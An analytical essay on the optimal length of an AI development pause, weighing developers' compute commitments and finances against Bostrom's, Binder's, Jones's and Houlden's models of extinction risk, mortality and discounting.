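AI companies buy compute years in advance, assuming that stronger models will bring in the revenue to pay for it. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on data centres through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. In September, the total was at least $518 billion, and Anthropic was obliged to pay about 80 percent of it whether or not it used the capacity, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. If Anthropic buys less from Google than it promised, it must pay the difference.

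A pause would not waste all that money, because Anthropic could use the chips to serve customers. In the first half of 2026, it took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving them. Most of its losses came from research and training, so a short pause might improve its finances, provided customers kept paying similar prices for older models. Payments for unused capacity would partly be a transfer from Anthropic to Google or Amazon, and the loss to society would come from the chips sitting idle.

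The difficulty grows as new chips arrive. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the equipment is delivered, more than twice its annualized revenue of $46 billion in spring 2026. If revenue stayed at that level, the $146.6 billion that Anthropic had in cash, short-term investments and credit lines at the end of September would cover the gap for about two and a half years, before counting salaries and other costs. The money could last longer, since the equipment will arrive gradually and the chips freed from training would bring in extra revenue.

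A company's losses can therefore stay manageable for some time and then bankrupt it. Amodei said in February that if he bought $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy, and that growth arriving just one year late would be enough to cause this (Fortune, 2026). He has bought less compute for Anthropic than he would if he were fully confident in growth, which also gives the company more room to survive a pause.

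Some contracts make a long revenue shortfall more expensive. Anthropic can pay part of its lease costs by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in notes that convert into shares. Their interest rate rises from 9 to 13 percent if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Broadcom may then get shares at 85 percent of the market price. Other costs fall as a pause goes on. Anthropic can largely cancel a deal with Elon Musk's xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, with 90 days' notice, so it would not have to bear the full cost throughout a year-long pause. Companies that knew a pause would be long could also stop ordering chips.

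Nobody seems to have estimated how these costs grow with each month of a pause, or how many researchers would leave companies that could no longer train new models. The effects of staff losses could outlast the pause, because a company that lost its best engineers would need time to rebuild its teams.

Other firms would share the losses if a pause bankrupted a large developer. Broadcom has guaranteed part of a $63 billion equipment lease to Anthropic and could owe up to about $43 billion. Google's specialised chips, which Broadcom produces, would be harder to re-lease than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, notes that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating the risk in the wider financial system. A pause of several years might strain these arrangements, though a six-week delay would hardly do so.

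## The best length if only people now alive count

A longer pause gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but some people who might have lived much longer with the help of advanced AI will die before it ends. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a February 2026 working paper, the philosopher Bostrom works out what length of delay is best for people who already exist. He takes the person-affecting view, which counts only their interests. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts people who may exist in the future, for later work.

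Bostrom prefers to compare building superintelligence to a risky operation for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette as other writers have. Without the operation, the patient may live for several months, with a danger of sudden death that grows each day. The operation could kill the patient at once or give many more years of good health. A better surgeon might come along later, but the disease might kill the patient first. The disease stands for ordinary death from age and illness, and the better surgeon stands for further safety research.

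A patient decides about one life, though, and can usually refuse, while launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who would say no. Bostrom answers that working out the trade-off is useful no matter who decides.

### Now or never

The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, a figure Bostrom gets by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73 and rounding. If the launch went well, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that rate people would live about 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

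(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. The limit rises to 98.6 percent if life after the launch would be twice as good, and falls to 33 percent if superintelligence would add only 20 years.

Bostrom's table of these limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", but he later wrote that it would be highly misleading to say the model shows a 97 percent risk to be acceptable. It shows only that average life expectancy would go up. A 96 percent chance that everyone dies now and a 4 percent chance of living 1,400 years average out to 56 years, which is more than the 40 expected otherwise, yet few people would take that bet. The comparison also leaves out the option of waiting until the risk is lower, which is the purpose of a pause.

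A reader pointed out that the same arithmetic would approve of killing 97 percent of people to give the other 3 percent very long lives. Bostrom replied that the simple model ignores how gains and losses are shared, which many people care about, and that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance.

The 97 percent is also the tolerable chance of extinction, not of misalignment. Bostrom thinks a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, so on his assumptions the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher, plausibly as high as 100 percent.

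### The best moment to launch

In a more useful model, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk. P is the probability that a launch at a given moment would kill everyone. Research lowers P at a rate r, so after t years it is P₀e^(−rt), where P₀ is the starting risk. Bostrom sets the yearly death rate at m₀ = 1/40 (2.5 percent) before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one.

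Consider what another year of waiting does for someone alive today. It lowers the risk by about rP, which is worth rP/m₁ years of life, and the person also gets to live through the year itself. But the person has a chance m₀ of dying during the year, and would then miss a 1 − P chance of living another 1/m₁ years. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gain, rP/m₁ + 1, has fallen to the loss, m₀(1 − P)/m₁. Multiplying both by m₁ gives the condition for launching:

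rP = m₀(1 − P) − m₁.

Solving it for P gives the risk at which people should launch, (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The starting risk does not appear in this expression. It affects only how long research takes to bring the risk down to that level, which is

t = (1/r) × ln[P₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

Bostrom's appendix gives the same formula. A negative result means it is best to launch at once. The results below assume a starting risk of 20 percent.

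| r | Fall in risk per year | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 19.4% | 0.3 years |
| 0.5 | 39% | 4.6% | 2.9 years |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.5% | 0.7 years |

The best wait is short when research reduces the risk either slowly or quickly. At r = 0.1, a year of research lowers the 20 percent risk by about 2 percentage points. Over the same year 2.5 percent of people die, and four fifths of them, or 2 percent of everyone, would have survived a launch and gained from it. The gain and the loss therefore nearly cancel from the first day. At r = 5, the risk falls to half a percent within nine months, and further research can remove little more. From a starting risk of 20 percent, the best wait is at most about 3.3 years, which occurs when the risk falls by about a quarter each year. If the risk falls by less than about 9 percent a year, no wait is worthwhile.

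Bostrom tabulates best waits for many combinations, using the yearly percentage fall in risk. This is a selection.

| Fall in risk per year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

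The paper mistakenly prints 14.3 years instead of the 31.4 in the table above. A reader who rebuilt the model found the error, and the formula also gives 31.4.

The best wait is longer than ten years only when the starting risk is very high and research is slow, and even then a lot of risk remains at launch. If the risk falls by 1 percent a year, people following this formula would launch with a 69 percent chance of killing everyone.

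Life expectancy also changes little near the best wait. With r = 0.5 and a starting risk of 20 percent, it is 1,120 years if people launch at once, 1,201 after a year's wait, 1,244 after the best wait of 2.9 years, and 1,212 after 5.4 years. Any wait between two and four years gives a life expectancy within 1 percent of the maximum. The model gives good reasons not to launch immediately, but little reason to choose two years over four.

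Another reader objected that the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary, and that a million years would make launching at once the best choice in nearly every case. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily but denied that it determines the results of his fuller models. It has little effect in this simpler model either. If nobody died after a successful launch, the 2.9-year wait would shrink by only about three weeks, because the gain is already so large that people mainly want to be sure of getting it. But if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the best wait would be 5.1 years.

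### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications. He first applies a discount of 3 percent a year, which lengthens most waits. He then supposes that life after a successful launch is better as well as longer, which makes people more eager to reach it. Finally, he allows for risk aversion, since few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

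To represent caution, he raises the total value of a life to the power of 0.74, a typical figure from studies of how people value extra years. This makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40, instead of 35 times. The studies support exponents between about 0.65 and 0.85, but they cover ordinary lifespans, so applying them to lives of many centuries is a guess.

| Assumptions | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 20%, falling 50% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 50% a year |
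|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount, life twice as good | none | 1.9 years | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| 3% discount, life ten times as good | none | 1.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.8 years |
| 3% discount, life twice as good, caution | 1.1 years | 2.3 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

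When safety research halves the risk every year, these assumptions change the best wait by about a year at most. They matter far more when research is slow. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best wait is zero in the basic model, 29 years with a 3 percent discount, and 4.4 years in the cautious version. These tables therefore give little guidance to anyone who expects slow progress on safety.

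Better lives can shorten the wait only so far. If the prize were infinitely good, people should still wait whenever the risk is above

(m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r),

where ρ is the discount rate. With a 3 percent discount, that is about 34 percent if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, and about 7 percent if it halves every year. People with an enormous amount to gain still want to make sure that they get it.

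Caution lowers the risk at launch less than one might expect. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the cautious version launches at about 21 percent risk if research removes a tenth of the risk each year, and at about 4 percent if it removes half.

### Hurrying to AGI and pausing there

Nobody can launch AGI yet, so Bostrom also works out how long people should pause between building it and deploying it widely. After AGI is built, he expects safety research to remove risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for five more years, and 2 percent a year after that. The table gives the best length for this pause, using all the assumptions of the cautious version and assuming that research before AGI removes 5 percent of the risk a year. The starting risk is the risk of launching today, if that were possible.

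| Years until AGI exists | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | none | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Bostrom concludes that the best pause usually lasts months or a few years. He assumes that research slows down at 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, and 32 of the 44 pauses in his full table end at one of those points. The length of the pause therefore depends largely on his guess about when research will slow down. If the burst of fast progress lasted three years, many of the best pauses would probably last about three years too.

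He then lets people choose how fast to reach AGI, and in many cases the best plan is to build it as soon as possible and pause once it exists. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose that AGI is 20 years away by default, the starting risk is 50 percent and research removes 5 percent of it a year until then. If people could build AGI today, their best plan in the model would be to do so, pause for 1.3 years and launch with a risk of about 26 percent. On the default schedule they would launch after about 21 years with a risk of about 10 percent. Launching early is better in the model despite the higher risk because so many people would die during the wait, and because the model discounts whatever the survivors would gain. Hurrying is no longer better when the risk is very high. If AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 80 percent, the best plan is to keep to the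 default schedule and then pause for 2.2 years.

This part of Bostrom's model gives little reason for or against a moratorium that starts now, because people in it can shorten the time before AGI but not lengthen it. It also treats the launch as a single event, so it leaves out the dangers of models that companies already use. Gan's results, by contrast, depend heavily on how dangerous it is to hold a strong model during a pause.

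Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He lists many ways a badly run pause could do harm and does not claim that anyone fully controls when AGI arrives.

### The death rate

A constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year gives people 40 more years on average, but real death rates are low for most of life and climb steeply in old age. Only about 0.75 percent of people now die each year, less than a third of the rate in Bostrom's model.

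The current death rate is the right one for deciding when to launch. If the launch is delayed by a year, people who die in that year miss its benefits, while those who will die 30 years from now can still benefit. The 40-year figure applies to the choice between launching now and never launching, where whole lifetimes are at stake.

The table below gives the best waits for other death rates, calculated with Bostrom's formula and again assuming a starting risk of 20 percent. Bostrom does not make this calculation. The 1 percent row accounts for people now alive dying at a higher rate as they age.

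| Yearly death rate | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.3 years | 2.9 years | 0.7 years |
| 1% | 8.6 years | 4.8 years | 0.9 years |
| 0.75% | 11.5 years | 5.4 years | 1.0 years |

The correction nearly doubles the wait in the middle case. When research is slow, it turns a launch within months into a delay of about a decade, so the finding that slow progress favours a quick launch depends mostly on the high death rate. At a death rate of 0.75 percent, waiting is pointless only if a 20 percent risk falls by less than about 2.6 percent a year, compared with 9 percent in the original model.

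Bostrom does not seem to have addressed the difference between the two rates, though he says in a footnote that the 40 years is a rounded figure. Some of his other points partly answer the objection. In the discussion under the paper, he notes that people who wait also face nuclear war, engineered pandemics and the breakdown of order. These dangers make delay riskier, but they would have to kill about 145 million people a year on average to raise the annual death rate from 0.75 to 2.5 percent.

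Discounting is a better defence. With a 3 percent discount rate and a future twice as good as the present, much of the loss from waiting comes from impatience, so the death rate affects the best length less. Lowering the death rate from 2.5 to 0.75 percent then lengthens the best wait for r = 0.5 from 2.1 years to 3.2, instead of from 2.9 to 5.4.

The pauses after AGI are even less sensitive. Bostrom tests what happens if the death rate changes when AGI arrives, assuming AGI is five years away and research before then removes 5 percent of the risk a year. If the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 a year, far below today's, a starting risk of 20 percent justifies a pause of 1.3 years instead of 9.4 months, and a starting risk of 50 percent justifies 6.3 years instead of 1.3. If the death rate doubles to 5 percent, the pause shrinks to 3.6 months for a 20 percent starting risk and stays at 1.3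 years for a 50 percent risk.

Bostrom thinks a sudden change would more likely be for the worse. Near-AGI systems could help people make biological weapons or set off a war, while new medicines would need years of trials. But if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch AGI, since most of them could expect to live that long. One critic objected that he never estimates how likely this is. Bostrom answered that longevity medicine has advanced slowly so far, and that the chance of AI speeding it up is another reason to hold any pause as late as possible.

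The risk figures can also come from Gan's scenario, which assumes that the risk at full speed is 75 percent and that each month of research removes 8.3 percent of later hazard. Both figures are judgments. If every catastrophe killed everyone, then by Bostrom's condition the best length for a pause at the start of takeoff would be just under four years with his death rate and a little over five with the current one. If the full-speed risk were 5 percent, the best lengths would be about nine months and two years, respectively.

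### The old, the poor and the worst-off

The best wait differs widely between people. With r = 0.5 and a starting risk of 20 percent, someone with a 10 percent chance of dying this year should want a launch in less than five months. At a 5 percent chance, the best wait is 1.6 years. A healthy young adult with a 0.1 percent chance should want to wait roughly ten years. People in poverty or constant pain also have less to lose and more to gain from a launch, so Bostrom expects them to favour an earlier date than comfortable people.

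Many ethicists give extra weight to the interests of whoever is worst off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom thinks this usually shortens the best wait, because the sick and the old may die before AI becomes safer. Giving extra weight to people in poor countries doesn't reverse this result, because they have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger. He gives no numbers for this effect.

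The best length depends on who counts as badly off. If people with few years left do, the old get more weight and the best moratorium is shorter. If people who have lived few years do, the young get more weight and it may be longer. Bostrom rejects the second standard. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would keep either alive until 50. He does not think the 10-year-old has the stronger claim to it.

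Bostrom also considers the idea that a life of about 70 years is full and years beyond it add little. This would significantly lengthen the best wait, since the old would gain little from a launch and the young could lose the ordinary lifespan they expect. He suspects that people find the idea plausible because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

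All these results assume that everyone gets the long life. If only about 3,000 billionaires did, a case one reader raised, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, and almost any risk would be too high. Bostrom accepts that people in the leading country, or those who build the system, might gain more than others, but treats the question of who benefits as outside the paper's scope.

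But the gains would have to be very unequal to change the timing much. Suppose that one person in ten lived for 1,400 years after a launch and everyone else lived as they do now. With the original death rate and r = 0.5, the best wait would rise only from 2.9 years to 3.4, although the highest risk at which a launch now could be justified would fall from 97 to 77 percent. If only one person in a hundred benefited, the best wait would be 5.6 years. In the first case, the nine people in ten who gained nothing would be right to oppose any launch that put their lives at risk, a conflict that doesn't show up in the average.

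### Children and the survival of humanity

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that counting years of life leaves out much of what living people want. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. A person-affecting view could include these wishes, since the people who have them already exist.

Bostrom replied that grandparents may accept a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, but adult children may want an earlier launch for the sake of their parents. He guesses that these effects roughly cancel. He thinks AI could help people understand the world better. He says the wish for humanity to survive belongs in an analysis that aims to minimise existential risk. He does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct, but sees it as one voice in a "moral parliament", where several ethical theories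 share influence over a decision.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected more strongly. He compared the view to being willing to kill others to avoid dying, and said that past generations who reasoned this way might have gambled humanity away on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments take an even narrower view, since they care little about foreigners and spend far more on current citizens than on the distant future. Habryka agreed that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but said this is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out.

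People disagree about how strong the wish is. One participant in the discussion cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people, when asked directly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. But the wish doesn't have to be strong to change the answer. Another reader reran Bostrom's basic model, assuming people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy to improve the odds for future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from about 19 percent to 6 percent.

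The wait grows this much because life expectancy changes so little around the best date. People can delay for years and lose little life expectancy, so even a modest concern for anyone else can determine how long they should wait. The reader's result therefore depends little on the exact figure of 10 percent. Bostrom's short waits hold only for people who care about nothing but their own lives, or whose other concerns happen to cancel out.

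### Whether the wait would ever end

Another objection is that following the model would mean postponing the launch forever. If the model gives a best wait of three years today, a government that reruns it next year for the people then alive, who also have 40 years left on average, will get three years again.

This would happen only if the risk had not fallen in the meantime. The risk at which people should launch depends on the death rates and the speed of research, and neither changes just because a year has passed. With r = 0.5, a 20 percent risk falls to about 12 percent after one year. Rerunning the model then gives a wait of 1.9 years instead of 2.9, so the launch date does not change. If research had stalled, a government would get a recommendation each year based on its new estimate of r. Under the basic model, a low enough estimate would lead it to launch, and a high estimate that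 kept proving wrong could keep it waiting indefinitely.

The worry is more serious when the same kind of people always decide. In the basic model, someone whose chance of dying this year is already 1 in 1,400 or less gains nothing from a launch this year, whatever the risk. Such people would change their minds as they aged, but if the decision always passed to a new group of healthy young adults, each group would have a reason to wait. Bostrom describes a version of this problem in which the people with influence are never very old or very sick and always prefer to wait decades.

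He also suggests that people might keep delaying a launch out of ordinary reluctance, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless delay, but a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion might keep waiting.

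## The best length if future generations count

Bostrom's waits are short because he counts only people alive today. On the impersonal view, which also counts future generations, extinction is a far greater loss because it prevents all later lives, so a longer pause is worth more. This can raise the best wait in his basic example from 2.9 years to about nine.

### Why extinction outweighs delay

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how much humanity loses by delaying advanced technology and space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10^13 stars. If 10 billion people could live around each one, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could support simulated people with experiences like ours, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives a second. This assumes that one star's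 resources could power 10^42 operations a second and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although these numbers seem to favour building everything as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so by his reasoning, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth "a delay of over 10 million years". For utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, he reduces the question to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" An existential risk is one that could end intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential.

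Taken alone, the 10 million years would justify almost any pause that made AI slightly safer. But humanity could die out from something else during the pause, and that risk, rather than the lost time, limits how long the pause should be.

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom also considered people who care only about existing lives, and said they should give more weight to speed. His 2026 paper therefore differs mainly in whose lives he counts. Häggström still finds the 2026 paper's focus on people alive today uncharacteristic, because Bostrom's early work helped to found longtermism, which emphasises the well-being of people in the far future.

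### When waiting stops lowering the risk

Damon Binder published a model in 2021 that gives the best length of a pause on the impersonal view. Bostrom describes it as a minimalist trade-off between the background risk of extinction and the risk of launching superintelligence. In the model, humanity faces a constant yearly chance b of dying out from other causes and can launch superintelligence at any time. A launch kills everyone with probability P, and otherwise makes humanity safe for good. The only aim is to reach that safe state.

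The chance that humanity lasts t years without a launch is e^(−bt), so the chance of success is

e^(−bt) × (1 − P).

Another year of waiting shrinks the first factor by a fraction b. If safety research lowers P at a rate r, the same year raises the second factor by a fraction rP/(1 − P). The best moment to launch is when these are equal:

rP/(1 − P) = b.

Solving for P gives a risk at launch of b/(b + r). If the risk starts at P₀, it takes

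t = (1/r) × ln[P₀(b + r)/b]

years to fall that far. This is almost the same as Bostrom's formula for people now alive, with the yearly chance that a person dies replaced by the yearly chance that humanity does. He set the first at 2.5 percent. If the second is 0.1 percent, waiting is 25 times cheaper. The table uses a starting risk of 20 percent.

| r | Risk at launch, b = 0.1% | Best wait, b = 0.1% | Risk at launch, b = 1% | Best wait, b = 1% |
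|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 30 years | 9.1% | 7.9 years |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 9.2 years | 2.0% | 4.6 years |
| 5 | 0.02% | 1.4 years | 0.2% | 0.9 years |

When future generations count, slow safety research calls for a longer pause rather than no pause. With b at 0.1 percent, an immediate launch is best only if a 20 percent risk falls by less than about 0.4 percent of its value each year, compared with a limit of about 9 percent in the person-affecting model.

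*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives an example of slow research, based on a guess that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and that each year of alignment work removes about one percentage point. If that pace held, Binder's rule would mean waiting the full 50 years until no risk was left. But cutting the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent is probably harder than cutting it from 50 to 49. If research instead removed 2 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best wait would be about 118 years, with a risk of nearly 5 percent remaining at launch.

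The last years of a long pause add little to humanity's chance of survival. With r = 0.5 and b = 0.1 percent, that chance is 80 percent if humanity launches at once, 95 percent after a pause of 2.9 years, 98.4 percent after six years, and 98.9 percent after 9.2 years, the best length.

### Other dangers during the wait

The choice of b matters a great deal, and the available figures are expert guesses. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* takes its figures from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over a century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 for all natural causes. He gives higher odds for technologies that are still developing. Engineered pandemics get 1 in 30, and two groups of less familiar man-made risks get 1 in 30 and 1 in 50. Together, these three risks come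 to about 8 percent a century, or a little under 0.1 percent a year.

The older dangers alone come to about 0.003 percent a year. If they were the only ones, the best wait for r = 0.5 would be about 16 years instead of nine. So the case against a long pause depends mostly on technologies such as synthetic biology. If these become much more dangerous during the pause, it may be better to have an aligned superintelligence first, so that it can help people handle them. For example, if r is 0.1 and b rises from 0.1 percent to 1 percent after ten years, the best wait falls from 30 years to ten, because each year of waiting after that adds more danger than research removes. Governments could also slow the dangerous technologies, which would reduce the need to hurry.

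Existing AI models also add to b. In Gan's scenario, keeping the model that exists at the start of takeoff carries a hazard of about 0.2 percent a month, or nearly 3 percent a year. If b stayed at that level, Binder's rule would give a wait of about 2.7 years for r = 0.5 and no wait for r = 0.1. Gan expects safety research to reduce this hazard during the pause, so those waits are probably too short.

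Individual governments may use a larger b than humanity should, because they care about their own survival. A state that saw a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction in a nuclear war, and thought superintelligence would protect it, would accept a 9 percent risk at launch when r is 0.1. For humanity as a whole, the acceptable risk might be 1 percent. Binder concludes that publishing a new safety technique could raise the total risk if it made superintelligence safe enough to tempt such a state to launch but still far too dangerous for everyone else.

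All this assumes that superintelligence would end the other dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the term "time of perils" for the view that today's high risk is temporary, and they cite the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted this view without defending it strongly. If humanity always faced a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, its expected future would be only 100 years, and cutting AI risk by one percentage point would add about one year. The 10-million-year figure in *Astronomical Waste* depends on the future being both long and fairly safe.

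Persistent danger by itself would lengthen the best pause, though. If superintelligence lowered the background risk from b to a smaller b′, the best risk at launch would be (b − b′)/(b + r), which is lower than if it removed the background risk entirely. If it only halved a background risk of 0.1 percent, the best wait for r = 0.5 would rise from 9.2 years to 10.6. Thorstad's objection weakens the claim that extinction outweighs everything else, including the costs to people who are alive during the pause.

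### Losing the future without dying out

A long pause could also do lasting political damage. Bostrom writes that the control apparatus built to enforce it could push the world towards totalitarianism. A national security exemption could move AI work into the military, where there would be less public oversight and a greater risk that someone would use AI to seize power. A pause might also become a permanent ban, and he thinks this is especially likely if the pause is international, since development could not continue elsewhere.

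On the impersonal view, a permanent tyranny or a permanent ban on advanced AI could be nearly as bad as extinction, because either would limit humanity's potential forever. So b can include the yearly chance of such an outcome. If a pause had a 0.5 percent chance per year of ending this way, b would rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. The best wait would fall from 30 years to about 13 for r = 0.1, and from 9.2 years to 5.7 for r = 0.5. Nobody has measured this chance. It depends on how governments enforce the pause, so a pause that needs little surveillance can reasonably last longer than one that needs a lot.

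People may also wrongly count the loss of superintelligence as a disaster. If humanity could flourish for millions of years without it, a permanent ban would be much less bad than extinction, so the chance of such a ban should count for less in b.

### Economic growth and the risk of extinction

Economists have studied a related choice, how much extinction risk to accept in return for faster growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (*American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024), Jones imagines AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly chance of killing everyone. A planner decides how many years to run the AI before switching it off for good. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up".

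The planner should stop when a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption, where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. In this example, g/δ is ten. For an average American today, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption is $40,000, a ratio of about six. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their well-being, so a year of life becomes more valuable relative to a year's consumption. The parameter γ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls.

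| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit. At γ = 2 or 3, well-being has an upper limit however rich people become, so they soon have little to gain from more growth and a great deal to lose.

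If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the ratio g/δ is 5. A year of American life is already worth more than that, so the planner should not run the AI at all. Jones notes that it may be best to delay using AI until safety research has lowered the risk, but does not model this. By the same formula, the planner would have to wait at least until the yearly risk fell below about 1.7 percent, which would take 1.8 years at r = 0.1.

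The planner accepts much more risk if AI also helps people live longer, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. In another version of the model, the planner takes the whole risk at once, when adopting the AI. With γ = 2, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 percent for growth of 10 percent a year, and only 7.1 percent for infinite consumption. If the AI halves the death rate as well as raising growth to 10 percent, the limit rises from 4.9 to 29 percent.

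Giving future people more weight has opposite effects in these two cases. If AI only makes people richer, the extinction risk the planner would accept falls towards zero as the planner stops discounting the future. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) explains that, without discounting, a future in which humans never die out has infinite value, while one that ends in extinction has only finite value. But if AI also halves the death rate, Jones finds that less discounting raises the acceptable risk to 91 percent, because the planner adds up everyone's well-being and longer lives mean more people alive at once. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population, so the planner would accept a 50 percent chance of extinction to get it.

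The 91 percent figure applies to a choice between longer lives now and never having them, whereas a pause only postpones them. Someone who hardly discounts the future loses very little if the same benefits arrive ten years later, so they should prefer to wait whenever research is lowering the risk.

Jones's planner also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, and Jones accepts that this could justify lower limits.

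### Adding safety progress to Jones's model

Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extends Jones's model with a pause during which research makes AI safer. Houlden first lets the economy grow by 2 percent a year without the AI. This change alone makes the gamble less attractive, and in the case closest to γ = 1 it cuts the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15.

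He then tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly extinction risk from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent, assuming the AI would raise growth to 30 percent. The pause increases the total value of the future by up to 3.3 percent in some cases and reduces it by around 0.4 percent in others. It helps only when the value of extra consumption falls slowly and either the planner discounts the future lightly or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. Otherwise, the loss from delayed growth outweighs the gain in safety.

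When the planner can choose the length, the best pauses in the original results include one of five years and one of 13, which cut the yearly risk from 1 percent to about 0.6 and 0.27 percent. A lower discount rate makes the best pause much longer. For planners whose value of extra consumption falls faster, the best choice in the original results was no pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the code had stopped at an answer that was better than those near it but not necessarily the best overall, and that with corrected code a pause is best in more cases. The original "no pause" results are therefore unreliable.

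### Discounting future people

Houlden points out that a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction from other causes has the same effect as discounting the future by 1 percent a year. So if life after a successful launch would be so good that present life hardly counts by comparison, adding the discount rate to b accounts for discounting in Binder's rule.

With b at 0.1 percent and r at 0.5, a discount rate of 1 percent cuts the best wait from 9.2 years to 4.5. A rate of 3 percent cuts it to 2.5 years, slightly less than in Bostrom's basic model for people now alive. When research is slow, with r at 0.1, a 3 percent rate makes it best to launch at once. An impersonal view that discounts future lives at the rate economists often use for money therefore leads to about as short a wait as one that ignores them.

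Whether that is reasonable depends on the reason for discounting. Future people may be richer, so an extra dollar would help them less, but that doesn't make their lives matter less. Discounting for the chance that they never exist is justified, but b already accounts for that chance. Many utilitarians reject any further discount, so on their view the longer waits are still best.

### A length both views could accept

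Many people are unsure how much weight to give future generations. Adding up lives would not settle this, because even a small probability that the impersonal view, which counts potential lives, is correct would let 10^29 potential lives a second outweigh everyone now alive. A fairer compromise compares proportional losses, treating a 1 percent fall in the life expectancy of living people as equal to a 1 percent fall in humanity's chance of coming through safely. The equal weights are arbitrary, but comparing proportions keeps the number of lives on either side from deciding the result by itself.

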